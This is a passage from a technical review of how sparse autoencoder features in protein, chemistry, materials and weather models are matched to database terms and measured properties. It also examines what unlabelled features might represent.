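| Zinc fingers | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Other features | 10 | 1–4 | 3–5 |
| All remaining terms | 103 | 4 | 5 |

Coverage of domains rose from 19.5–28.1% to about 76%. With the Matryoshka autoencoder, the large model gained 143 domain terms but only 18 terms of all other kinds. Its coverage outside domains was still 18% (40 of 220). More than half the terms on the list are domains, so a list with fewer of them would have given a much lower total.

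That autoencoder's five matches in the last row are all targeting peptides, short stretches that direct a protein to a particular part of the cell. None of the other 98 terms had a matching feature. Parsan and colleagues followed Simon and Zou's method, whose vocabulary includes binding sites, so many of the 98 terms probably refer to sites of one or a few amino acids.

The large model's labelled share, at 13% or less, was lower than in Simon and Zou's best layer, even though concept coverage was higher. Every feature counts equally towards this share, however much it contributes to the model's output. Parsan and colleagues used ESMFold, a program that predicts a protein's folded shape from ESM-2's activations, to test what a whole dictionary preserves. They removed the activations from every layer of ESM-2 except the last, and replaced the last layer's with the autoencoder's reconstruction.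 On 17 test proteins, the predicted shapes were off by 3.2 ångströms on average, compared with 2.9 using the original last layer and 15.1 with all the activations removed. A dictionary can therefore preserve nearly everything ESMFold needs from ESM-2 even when Swiss-Prot labels only a small share of its features. Repeating the test with only the labelled features would show how much of the predicted shape depends on them.

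### Why domains match more often than sites

The features in the ESM-C activations that Lu and colleagues used as input to RumiFold also covered a smaller share of the terms for sites than of those for domains, repeats and motifs. They covered 12% of the terms for binding sites and 10% for active sites, compared with 21% for domains, repeats and motifs.

The training task, predicting missing amino acids, probably explains some of this difference. Recognising a protein as a kinase can improve a model's predictions at hundreds of positions, while recognising the active site helps with only a few. Features that detect families are therefore very useful for this task. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found that ESM-2 represents a protein with both general and family-specific features.

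The terms may also be too broad. If ten unrelated enzyme families share a term for a kind of active site, and the dictionary has a separate feature for the site in each family, each feature may activate on too few of the sites to get the label, as in the example of the knight on f3. A domain term usually applies to similar proteins, so one feature can activate on most of them. Scoring recall by domain also favors terms that cover long stretches of a protein.

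The size of the dictionary affects how finely features divide these terms. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation that develops the ESMC protein models (the same family as RumiFold's ESM-C), gives an example in its *ESMC SAE Overview*. With a small dictionary, one feature might be active on all metal-binding sites, while a larger dictionary might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. The larger dictionary could then have no single feature that matches a general metal-binding term, even though it describes the sites in more detail.

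Few features match binding sites, but attention patterns suggest that protein models represent some of these sites in a form that single features do not match. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each position in the sequence draws on the others. *From conservation scores to language models* cites an analysis in which up to 51% of attention went to binding sites, compared with a background rate of 4.8%. That analysis also shows only a correlation.

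### Does the larger model contain more biology, or is it easier to read?

The 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 may contain more of the information in Swiss-Prot, or the autoencoder may be better at separating that information into features. The difference matters to an auditor because a term without a feature in the small model could be either missing from the network or present but not separated out by the autoencoder.

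Parsan and colleagues also found evidence, without using the autoencoder, that the larger model contains more information. They measured how changes at one position affect a model's predictions at others, and used this to predict which amino acids far apart in the sequence touch in the folded protein. They scored each model on the accuracy of its most confident predictions, counting half as many predictions as the protein has amino acids. The larger model was consistently more accurate than the smaller one.

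The improvement in matching was also broad. The large model had a higher F1 score on over 400 of the 476 terms, by 0.25 on average in the head-to-head comparison. Many terms therefore improved without reaching the cut-off of 0.5.

Other research on what protein models store could explain why most of the newly matched terms were domains. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* argues that ESM-2 stores which amino acids tend to change together in related proteins. Its evidence includes the structure predictor's errors on isoforms, alternative versions of a protein that may lack part of it. The predictor gave the remaining fragments the same shape as in the full protein, even where this left water-repelling amino acids exposed and the fragment would more likely have been unfolded. The paper also cites findings that accuracy depends strongly on how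 many related proteins were in the training data. If ESM-2 works mainly by storing these amino acid patterns for each protein family, a model with more parameters can store them for more families, so more domain terms would have a matching feature.

But the autoencoder settings probably made the small model look worse than it is. Parsan and colleagues allowed 100 active features per amino acid for both models, although the autoencoder has to reconstruct 2,560 numbers per amino acid for the large model and only 320 for the small one. With 100 active features for 320 numbers, an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations closely even if few of its features represent anything specific.

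Simon and Zou's result on the same small model supports this explanation. With half as many features, they covered 143 of 433 terms (33%), while Parsan and colleagues covered 72 or 95 of 476 (15% or 20%). Simon and Zou had some advantages, since they chose each layer's autoencoder from twenty by its agreement with Swiss-Prot, and 143 is the count for the best layer. Still, if the small model's coverage can be this much higher, a considerable part of the gap between the two models comes from the dictionaries.

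The revised version of Simon and Zou's preprint adds an ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters and finds substantially more concepts in it than in the smallest model. Reviewers of the first version had asked for larger models but also pointed to work suggesting that ESM-2 improves only up to 150 million parameters and then does worse on some practical tasks. A model with more of these concepts may therefore not be more useful for a particular task.

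Most likely the larger model contains more information about protein families and its dictionary also isolates that information better. Researchers could measure the two effects separately by training a probe for each of the 476 terms on both models. If the probes for a term did equally well on both models but only the larger model had a matching feature, the smaller model would contain the information but its dictionary would have failed to isolate it.

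### Describing every feature

Some researchers have a language model describe the features, so that even features that match no term get a label. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues partly used this method in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (2025). According to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* (2025), they used the chatbot Claude to compare features with what was known about each protein, including its family, molecular function and location in the cell. Function and location are also two of the three branches of the Gene Ontology. Claude then described each feature in plain English, for example as a detector of proteins that carry ions or amino acids across the cell's outer membrane.

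The features most often corresponded to protein families and to certain functions, including several metabolic and biosynthetic processes. This agrees with the Swiss-Prot results. But the comparison used properties of whole proteins, so it could not show whether a feature marks a particular site. MIT does not report how many features corresponded to a known property.

Biohub used language-model agents to describe every feature in a dictionary for its protein model, ESMC. Biohub recruited the team behind the earlier ESM models from the company EvolutionaryScale, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). The largest ESMC has 6 billion parameters and 80 layers. The main autoencoder reads layer 60, has 16,384 features and keeps the 64 strongest at each amino acid. The primary source for the autoencoders is *Language Modeling Materializes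 a World Model of Protein Biology* (2026), a preprint by Candido, Hayes and colleagues that Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf* cites.

Biohub's researchers chose the number of features, 16,384, before training, although *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* presents the 16,384 features as a finding about how the model organises protein biology. They also trained dictionaries of 8,192 to 131,072 features on the same layer, and would have had 131,072 descriptions if they had asked the agents to describe the largest one.

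An agent asked to describe a feature will almost always write something, so a full set of descriptions does not show that every feature has a clear meaning. A tested label is different because a feature can fail to get one, and most do under Simon and Zou's rule. In another dictionary of 16,384 features, trained on RumiFold's ESM-C input, Lu and colleagues found a tested label for only 21.3% of the active features.

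Researchers can test descriptions too. Simon and Zou gave Claude 40 proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, along with their Swiss-Prot entries, and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on proteins, and they compared its predictions with the real values for 1,200 features. A description that fits only a few examples should do badly. But the test uses each protein's highest activation, so the description "active on kinases" could pass without specifying where in the kinase the feature is active. Biohub's overview gives no accuracy for the ESMC descriptions.

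Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that GPT-5 agents wrote the descriptions. The agents assigned 2,984 features to ligand-binding sites and 1,189 to catalytic function, together about a quarter of the dictionary, but only 2,254 to domains. This is nearly the reverse of the Swiss-Prot results, where most matches are domains and few are sites.

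One possible reason is that the agents found site features too specific to match a general Swiss-Prot term. Another is that they named features after the best-known function of the proteins that activate them. For example, a feature that detects one enzyme family by a few amino acids near the active site could be described as catalytic, even if it is not active on the catalytic amino acids. Comparing the positions where these 4,173 features activate with annotated sites, one family at a time, would help decide between the explanations.

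Hu and colleagues also used the features to sort 974 microbial enzymes into 161 classes, after training a simple classifier on 3,894 others. Using only which 64 features were most active in each protein, the classifier was right 78.9% of the time. BLAST, the sequence-search program, was right about 92% of the time when it found a relative, and 80.5% of the time overall, counting as failures the 123 proteins for which it found none. The features were more useful for those 123 proteins, where the classifier's first five guesses included the correct class 62.1% of the time.

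This is good evidence that the features carry information about enzyme function, including some that BLAST misses. But it does not test the descriptions, because the classifier uses only the feature activations. Hu and colleagues checked the descriptions of the most informative features for each broad class of enzyme and found that they fit known biochemistry. For hydrolases, which break bonds using water, the top feature's description refers to a well-known arrangement of catalytic amino acids. This check covered only a few of the most informative features, so it does not give an error rate for the other 16,000 or so.

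### Comparing the counts

A dash in the table means MIT's article or Biohub's overview gives no figure. The labelled shares for Parsan and colleagues are upper limits because they are based on counts of feature-term pairs, in which a feature with several matching terms appears more than once.

| Study | Model | Dictionary size | Vocabulary | Matching rule | Labelled share | Concept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
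| Simon and Zou | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 10,240 | 433 Swiss-Prot terms | F1 above 0.5 on two sets of proteins | Up to 25% per layer | Up to 33% |
| Simon and Zou, neurons only | Same | 320 neurons | Same | Same | Up to 14% | Up to 3% |
| Parsan and colleagues | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 20,480 | 476 Swiss-Prot terms | F1 above 0.5 | At most 1–4% | 15–20% |
| Parsan and colleagues | ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 20,480 | 476 Swiss-Prot terms | F1 above 0.5 | At most 12–13% | 49% |
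| Gujral and colleagues | A protein language model | – | Known families, functions and cell locations | Comparison and description by Claude | – | – |
| Biohub | ESMC, 6 billion parameters | 16,384 | None; free text | Description by agents | – (all described) | Not applicable |

Only the two rows for Parsan and colleagues come close to a fair comparison between models, and even there both models use the same settings, which suit the large one better. Simon and Zou's percentages come from the best of six layers. The two Swiss-Prot lists also differ, and if the 43 additional terms on the longer one are mostly rare, they lower the coverage even when the model is the same.

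A larger dictionary tends to cover more terms, partly by chance, but its labelled share can fall if the added features are too specific for any term. Coverage rises from 33% in Simon and Zou's small model to 49% in Parsan and colleagues' large one, while the labelled share falls from 25% to 13% or less. To tell how much of either change comes from the model, researchers would need to train dictionaries of the same size in the same way on both models.

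## What happens where a field offers measured properties instead of named concepts?

Materials scientists, chemists and meteorologists mostly record quantities that vary continuously, such as band gap, formation energy, solubility and air pressure, rather than concepts that are either present or absent, such as a zinc finger in a protein. Labels based on these quantities are harder to interpret than a match with a term, because properties tend to rise and fall together and one feature may fit several of them. There is also less evidence than for proteins. Two studies from December 2025 labelled features of a chemistry model and a weather model, while research on crystals mostly probes whole layers rather than individual features.

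### Correlation instead of F1

An F1 score requires a yes-or-no label for every input, so for a measured quantity researchers usually calculate a correlation instead. Pearson's $r$ is 1 if the feature and the property rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Its square is the fraction of the variance in one that the other accounts for. Spearman's $\rho$ compares only rank order, so it also suits a feature that rises with the property along a curve. Researchers fit a regression to predict a property from many neurons or features at once, as McGrath and colleagues did for graded chess concepts.

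Researchers could also turn the property into a term, such as "band gap above 3 electronvolts", and go back to using F1. But then a crystal at 2.9 counts as a "no" and one at 3.1 as a "yes", and the score depends on where they set the threshold.

Correlation can understate how well a sparse autoencoder feature tracks a property, because these features are zero for most inputs. Suppose a feature is active on exactly the 1% of molecules with the highest solubility and ranks them correctly. Its Spearman correlation with solubility over all molecules is only about 0.17, because it is zero for the other 99%, whose solubility still varies. It would have to be active on about 3% of molecules to reach 0.3. Researchers who look only at the overall correlation may therefore miss a feature that detects extreme values perfectly.

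### When two properties fit the same feature

In an invented example, a feature of a crystal network correlates 0.6 with band gap, so a researcher labels it "band gap". But it also correlates 0.7 with electronegativity difference, which measures how unevenly the atoms in a compound attract electrons, and the two properties correlate 0.8 with each other. The partial correlation estimates how closely the feature follows band gap among crystals with the same electronegativity difference. With $f$ for the feature, $g$ for band gap and $e$ for electronegativity difference, it is

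$$r_{fg\cdot e} = \frac{r_{fg} - r_{fe}\,r_{ge}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{fe}^2)(1-r_{ge}^2)}} = \frac{0.6 - 0.7 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1-0.49)(1-0.64)}} \approx 0.09$$

Controlling for electronegativity difference removes almost all of the feature's correlation with band gap. Controlling for band gap still leaves a partial correlation of about 0.46 with electronegativity difference. In a regression, electronegativity difference alone accounts for 49% of the feature's variance, and adding band gap raises this to only 49.4%. "Band gap" is therefore the wrong label, even though its correlation of 0.6 with the feature looks respectable.

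"Electronegativity difference" may be wrong too, since a third property that nobody included could displace it in the same way. Measurement error can also make it look like the better label even when it isn't, because electronegativities come from a table, while the band gap values contain errors that weaken the feature's correlation with band gap.

Partial correlation can only adjust for properties that someone has recorded. A simulator can, in principle, change one property while holding the others fixed. *PiCo* (2026) takes a similar approach, training linear probes for models of Earth-observation images using simulated forest scenes with known values for each physical quantity.

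### Crystals: readable properties, few labelled features

Most of the crystal research concerns interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on each atom. In *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, Stepurko and Laulainen (2026) probed two of these networks, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, for nine properties of 154,875 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database. The networks were not trained on five of the nine properties, including band gap. The probes used decision trees to predict each property from the activations of a whole layer, averaged over the crystal.

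One baseline predicted the same properties from the chemical formula alone, because many properties depend heavily on which elements are present. Oxides and fluorides often have wide band gaps, for example, so a feature that only detects oxygen or fluorine could correlate well with band gap. Another baseline repeated the probing on copies of the networks with random weights.

| Property | Formula only | ORB-v3 | UMA-S | Gain from training the network |
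|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy above hull (how far a crystal is from the most stable alternative) | 0.296 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.38–0.41 |
| Band gap | 0.698 | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.27–0.30 |
| Crystal system (seven symmetry classes) | 0.520 | 0.622 | 0.817 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 0.882 | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Density | 0.888 | 0.982 | 0.983 | 0.03–0.06 |

The scores are $R^2$, except for crystal system, which is scored by F1 averaged over the seven classes. The bulk modulus score of 0.95 is only slightly above the 0.88 from the formula alone and the roughly 0.9 from an untrained network. The result for energy above hull is much better evidence that the networks learned something from training.

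Crystal system also gave a misleadingly high score. Some of UMA-S's activations change when a crystal is rotated, although its symmetry stays the same. A probe that used all the activations scored 0.897, but its score fell to 0.408, below the baseline from the formula, when Stepurko and Laulainen randomly rotated 1,000 test crystals. The probe had relied on the orientation in which the database stores its crystals. With an untrained UMA-S, the score also fell, from 0.85 to 0.32. The 0.817 in the table comes from activations that rotation does not change.

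A probe with a high $R^2$ can also make errors large enough to matter in practice. For energy above hull, the typical error was 90 to 103 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, while 90% of the less stable crystals found in nature or the laboratory are within 67 meV per atom of the most stable alternative. The probe is therefore too inaccurate to be used to judge whether a borderline crystal is stable.

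These probes show that a layer contains information about a property, but not that any single feature represents it. For band gap, decision trees did substantially better than a weighted sum of the same activations. A single direction can do no better than the best weighted sum, so a label on one feature could not capture all of the layer's information about band gap.

*In the age of big data and AI* (Al-Fahdi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to labelling directions. It describes studies of this kind on crystals as scarce. It compares two potentials, Allegro and MACE, with calculated measures of chemical bonding in 5,978 non-metallic crystals. In MACE, the direction along which activations vary most has a correlation of −0.79 with the atom's electric charge. The direction with the next most variation has a correlation of 0.72 with the total strength of the atom's bonds, but also one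 of −0.41 with charge, so neither property alone describes it.

The Allegro network assigns an energy to each pair of neighbouring atoms. This energy has a correlation of 0.82 with calculated bond strength but only 0.64 with the distance between the atoms. Al-Fahdi and colleagues conclude that the network learned more than a transformation of distance. However, bond strength falls with distance along a curve, so a linear correlation understates how much distance explains. On a measure that also detects curved relations, the gap is smaller, with 0.82 for bond strength and 0.68 for distance. Linear probes predicted bond strength from Allegro's activations with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Since Allegro receives both the distance and the elements as input, a probe given only those two would show how much of this accuracy depends on what the network learned.

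Other studies use symmetry or electronic structure as the reference. *Composable Crystals* (2026) builds a set of learned concepts into a crystal model. A small network uses a crystal's concepts to identify its space group (one of 230 symmetry types) 67% of the time and its broader crystal family (one of six) 77% of the time. *MatBind* (2026) finds that a text encoder for materials groups compounds more strongly by band gap than by crystal system. *Robust and Interpretable Adaptation of Equivariant Materials Foundation Models via Sparsity-Promoting Fine-Tuning* (Cho et al., 2026) adapts a potential by changing only some of its weights and finds a larger role for *d* orbitals in transition metals, as a chemist would expect. None of these studies reports a share of labelled features comparable to the figures for ESM-2.

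A label from one potential may also not carry over to another. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) examines how differently these networks organise chemical space. Stepurko and Laulainen found that, after removing the effect of an atom's element, its nearest neighbours in ORB-v3 and UMA-S overlap by only about a quarter. A linear map from one network's activations to the other's still preserved most of the probes' accuracy, so the two networks hold much the same information about properties but arrange it differently.

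### A chemistry model with 14 groups and 1,613 descriptors

Chemistry has some named concepts as well as quantities. In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) used both to study SMI-TED, a model with 289 million parameters. SMI-TED reads molecules written as text and compresses each into 768 numbers. They trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features on 5 million molecules, keeping the 80 strongest features for each molecule, and it accounted for about 97% of the variance.

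The named concepts were 14 functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms such as a hydroxyl or a nitrate. A program can find these in any molecule, so no labels are missing. For every feature and neuron, a simple classifier was trained to predict each group. The last column below gives the F1 score of a detector that always predicts the group is present, calculated from how common the group is in the training sample.

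| Functional group | Share of molecules | Best feature (F1) | Best neuron (F1) | Always on (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Thiol | 1.0% | 0.900 | 0.135 | 0.019 |
| Primary amine | 8.6% | 0.697 | 0.431 | 0.159 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.838 | 0.654 | 0.567 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.677 |
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.938 |

The best feature beat the best neuron for all 14 groups, most clearly for the rare ones, but the feature's score of 0.945 for alkyl carbon is hardly better than guessing without any information would achieve. The perfect score for nitrate is the best of five test rounds, not the average, and a round may have contained very few nitrates.

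The neurons' low scores on rare groups also understate how much information the neurons carry about those groups. Cohen and colleagues weighted the two classes equally in training, so missing one nitrate counted as much as about a thousand false positives. A neuron that classified 95% of nitrates and 95% of other molecules correctly would have an F1 of only about 0.04 because nitrates are rare.

For quantities, they used 1,613 descriptors, which are numbers a program calculates from a molecule's structure. On average, each descriptor had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.3 with about 6 features and 66 neurons. They see this as a sign that the features separate chemical properties better than the neurons do. Part of the difference comes from sparsity, because a feature that is rarely active is unlikely to reach a correlation of 0.3 with anything that varies across all molecules.

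The best matches fit this explanation. The strongest, at 0.89, was with a descriptor that adds up values over carbon atoms with one triple and one single bond. The third strongest, at 0.75, was with one that depends on three-membered rings. Both descriptors are zero for any molecule without the relevant structure, so they behave much like named concepts. Cohen and colleagues searched nearly 10 million pairs and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. Confounding is a greater risk, because many descriptors grow with the size of the molecule and the researchers report no partial correlations.

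They then set features to zero (ablation) and let the model write out the altered molecule. Removing a carbonyl feature replaced the carbonyl group with a chain of five carbons and kept the rest of the molecule. Of 2,501 features active in a sample of 10,000 molecules, 749 (30%) produced at least some new, valid molecules when removed. Setting single neurons to their average value never produced any, but this may be a much smaller change than removing a feature. Removing random directions of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

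The study's claims about biological function are weaker. Features and neurons predicted toxicity to mitochondria equally well. Cohen and colleagues report that only 19 features were statistically significant predictors, compared with 213 neurons, but ordinary significance tests don't work when there are more features (6,144) than molecules (3,742). They also found a feature active on three molecules that all bind to opioid receptors. This could easily be a coincidence, because two of the three molecules are closely related and the researchers found the feature by searching for the one whose molecules shared the most biological targets.

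*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) matches features to atoms and substructures, and *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) tests features on 10 functional groups in 10,000 molecules. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) correlates the internal factors of a drug-design network with polarity and solubility in fat. Its method compresses 256 numbers into 128, so there is no large dictionary of features to label.

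### A weather model and its hurricane feature

GraphCast, DeepMind's weather forecasting model, was trained on 40 years of reconstructed global weather. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained autoencoders on the eighth of its 16 layers, which holds 512 numbers for each of 40,962 points around the globe. They compared the autoencoders' features with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) and blocking events, in which a weather pattern stays in place for days.

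For cyclones, the best feature in a dictionary of 4,096 had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best neuron. Only about one point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so even a neuron that classified 98% of points correctly both inside and outside cyclones would score about 0.01. The low score is therefore weak evidence for MacMillan and Ouellette's view that the neuron's performance is essentially random. Their map of one of the most informative neurons is better evidence, because it looks unrelated to cyclones. For atmospheric rivers, a single neuron reached 0.30, perhaps because these rivers closely follow the amount of water vapour in the air. No feature matched blocking events well, and the best score was 0.1. GraphCast may represent blocking across many features or in other layers.

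Many features also followed daily or yearly cycles. So did the features of a GraphCast with random weights, because the weather data have these cycles. Two features of the trained model tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model inferred the ice extent from other variables, but note that they show only a correlation. The season is an obvious confounder, since any polar feature with a yearly cycle would correlate with ice. A stronger test would be to remove the average yearly cycle and check whether the features still follow years with unusually little ice. Some other features were active in the pattern of GraphCast's internal grid, often with no relation to the weather.

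To test the cyclone feature, they changed its strength by between −50% and +50% at every step of a ten-day forecast for Hurricane Ida. Stronger activation gave faster winds and lower pressure, and weaker activation the opposite. The +50% run produced an impossible storm, but the others roughly kept Ida's path. They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physics. Around the eye of a cyclone, the pressure gradient should approximately balance the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

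$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the speed of the wind around it, $g$ gravity and $f$ the strength of the Coriolis effect. For moderate changes, the winds in the forecast matched those calculated from the pressure. The feature clearly influences the strength of storms, but it is less clearly responsible for the physical balance. Later layers may correct whatever they receive, which MacMillan and Ouellette do not rule out.

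### Values for almost any input, names for few ideas

An auditor in these fields can test a label on almost any input, even one that nobody has studied. A program can compute all 1,613 descriptors for a new molecule, and a simulation can give the band gap of a new crystal. Some values take a lot of computation, and only 12,853 of the 154,875 crystals had a bulk modulus. But researchers leave out crystals without a value, whereas they count a protein without an annotation as a negative example. The values also contain errors. Standard simulations underestimate band gaps by roughly 30–50%, so a feature that matches the simulated values perfectly may be reproducing the error.

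Fields that offer measured properties have fewer named concepts to use as labels. Cohen and colleagues point out that chemistry has no equivalent of Swiss-Prot. MacMillan and Ouellette had labels for three kinds of event, and they note that researchers disagree about what counts as a coherent structure in a moving fluid. Most recorded properties describe the input or the final result, but an auditor often wants to know about the steps in between.

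Chemical bonds are the best-known idea at this middle level, but there is no single correct way to decide where a bond exists. Al-Fahdi and colleagues describe a family of compounds in which all but one of the tested methods based on distances and angles miss the bonds between metal atoms. A method based on calculated bond strength finds them, but in one of the compounds it also labels phosphorus atoms about 3.0 ångströms apart as bonded, beyond the limit of about 2.8 that chemists use. If a network had a feature for bonds, the feature's score would depend on which method supplied the labels.

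## What are the features that no database term fits?

Most features in protein dictionaries have no label. Swiss-Prot terms leave at least three quarters of the features in each layer of the smallest ESM-2 unexplained. Lu and colleagues used a much longer list of terms, but 86% of RumiFold's live features still had no label. Nearly half of Geneformer's features matched nothing in five databases.

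Some of these features may represent biology that nobody has described, but there are more ordinary explanations. A feature may be noise from the way the autoencoder reconstructs activations. It may be more specific than any database term, for example by responding to only one branch of a large enzyme family. The database may lack the annotations that would have produced a match. Or the feature may track something the vocabulary does not cover, such as an amino acid's distance from the start of the chain.

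| Explanation | What a researcher should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Noise | Retraining does not reproduce the feature, and the places where it is most active have nothing in common |
| Finer than any term | Nearly all its activity falls inside regions with one broad term, but it marks only some of those regions or a small part of each |
| Missing annotations | Another database, or a close relative of the protein, has the label where the feature is active |
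| Outside the vocabulary | Something simple that the term list omits, such as position in the chain, predicts where the feature is active |
| A new concept | The feature marks a consistent pattern, none of the other explanations accounts for it, and an experiment shows that the pattern matters |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same feature. A claim that a feature is novel also depends on ruling out the other explanations, so its strength depends on how thoroughly they were searched for.

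### Annotations missing from Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou report a Nudix motif that was missing from Swiss-Prot but present in InterPro, and a similar case with Peptidase S1, a domain of enzymes that cut other proteins. One feature is active on water-repelling amino acids near disulfide bonds, across about 80 amino acids of this domain. It is also active on a protein for which InterPro records the domain but Swiss-Prot does not.

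Two cases that InterPro supports are not enough to establish that apparent false positives often indicate missing annotations. Measuring how often they do would require checking every case in a random sample of apparent false positives, including those that look like plain mistakes.

Both features also match a Swiss-Prot term well, which is how the exceptions were noticed. Missing annotations are less likely to explain why a feature has no label at all. A feature that activates at every real site and nowhere else loses its label only if about two thirds or more of those sites are missing from the database.

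Gaps that large do occur in the labels for binding sites. Feature 9047, which matches no Swiss-Prot term, is active on a few conserved amino acids in bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Swiss-Prot has written descriptions of what most of these proteins do, but does not mark where they bind anything. Simon and Zou found one protein with marked binding sites, which were right next to the positions where the feature was active. From this they proposed binding sites for a sugar compound and a magnesium ion in an unmarked protein, though they say the proposal needs further validation. If they are right, the feature has no label because Swiss-Prot is missing binding sites for a familiar group of enzymes.

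Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated the search for missing labels. Their pipeline compares each feature with more than 20 sources of annotations. It also aligns the protein structures around where the feature is active, to check whether they share a shape, and has a language model write a description. A protein that has the shape but lacks the matching label is a candidate for correction. They found at least 491 missing labels at the topology level of CATH, which groups protein domains by their overall fold.

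A purpose-built classifier can add many more. *CATHe* describes a network that takes a protein language model's activations as input and was trained on 1,773 CATH superfamilies. The network supplied CATH labels for 4.62 million domains that Pfam listed and CATH did not. But it needed labelled examples of every superfamily, whereas an autoencoder trains without labels. Its results are also a reason to treat automatic labels as provisional. The expected error rate was below 0.5%, but a comparison of predicted structures confirmed only about 91% of the labels for human proteins. Some of the other 9% may be correct labels on badly predicted structures.

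### An unannotated protein is not necessarily new

Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, seem a promising place to look for new biology because roughly half of their genes have no known function. In *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself*, Lindsey screened about 600 uncharacterised phage proteins with two larger versions of ESM-2, using the models' whole activations rather than autoencoder features. An AI research platform from the company Goodfire ran the experiments and drafted the report, and the researchers directed and reviewed its work.

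About 90 of the 600 proteins had activations far from those of any protein with a known function, and many of these formed small clusters, as undiscovered families might. Lindsey then searched the sequence databases for all 600. He found a near-identical match for 94% of them, with a median of 98% of amino acids the same, and no relative for only 32. Only seven of those 32 were among the roughly 90 with unusual activations. There was almost no correlation (0.03) between how unusual a protein's activations were and whether it lacked a relative.

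The last step was to predict structures for the 32 and compare them with known ones. None had a convincing new fold. Six resembled known folds, four were too short to form a domain, and 22 folded weakly or gave no confident structure.

Lindsey concludes that most of this "dark matter" is not novel, which is true of the sequences but less clear for the proteins' functions. For 82% of the proteins with a match, the matching entry was labeled "uncharacterized" or "hypothetical", and only about 10% of the matches supplied a specific function. One protein, for example, was identical to FlhD, a well-studied *E. coli* regulator missing from the phage database because it is a bacterial protein. The 22 weakly folded proteins are also unresolved. Lindsey interprets them as disordered fragments, but structure prediction is less reliable for proteins without known relatives.

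If a feature activates mostly on unannotated proteins, a researcher should first check whether those proteins have annotated relatives, and then whether they have a known fold.

### Features finer than a term

A feature can be narrower than a term by marking only part of each region the term covers, or by marking only some of those regions. Simon and Zou count recall by domain, so a feature loses its label only for missing whole regions. A feature that is active in less than a third of a term's domains, such as those of one subfamily, gets no label even if it is never active outside the term's domains.

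Many unlabelled features are probably detectors of this kind. Feature 9047 belongs to a group of three features that are active in glycosyltransferases but have no Swiss-Prot label. One of them is barely active on the proteins that most strongly activate the other two, so it appears to respond to a narrower set of these enzymes.

Setlur and colleagues studied features that mark different parts of the same region. They trained new autoencoders on three layers of the smallest ESM-2 and looked for features with the same InterPro label. Four features in the fourth layer shared the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", which is correct for all of them but does not distinguish the parts they mark. In one protein, one feature was active at both ends of a stretch rich in helices and another in the middle of that stretch. A third was active on the connections between two such stretches,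 and the fourth on the next helical stretch. When these features were active on the same protein, their positions did not overlap at all in about 81% of cases.

To measure how common this is, they trained a classifier for each feature to predict, from the local shape of the protein, where the feature would be active. They then compared the lists of shape measurements that the classifiers relied on, and counted two features as geometrically distinguishable if the cosine similarity between their lists was below 0.5. In the fourth layer, 77.5% of the 578 groups of features with a shared InterPro label were distinguishable, compared with 59% of 120 groups in the second layer and 69% of 45 in the sixth.

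These percentages are less direct evidence than the example. Two classifiers can rely on different measurements and still pick out the same shape, because some measurements, such as curvature and torsion, tend to change together. If shape barely predicts a feature, the list of measurements is largely accidental and will differ from any other list. Shape predicted all four features in the example well, but it did not predict most features in the dictionary well. Training two classifiers for the same feature on different proteins would show how often the rule counts one feature as two.

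### Features outside the vocabulary

An unlabelled feature may correspond to something ordinary that the researchers' list left out. Simon and Zou's scoring, for example, left out repeats and membrane-crossing stretches. Both appear in *ESMC SAE Features*, a published table describing a dictionary of features from the protein model ESMC. According to the descriptions, three of the first twelve features detect helices that cross a membrane, and one mainly responds to the repeats in collagen. This gives only a rough idea of how often features might go unlabelled for this reason, because twelve features are a small sample from a different model, and a language model wrote the descriptions. Still, adding those two kinds of annotation would be an easy way to reduce the unlabelled share.

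A feature could represent a real short motif and still match no database term, because few short motifs have been catalogued. They are hard to catalogue because someone has to find protein regions with the same function and then align them. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database had only about 350 curated motifs as of 2025.

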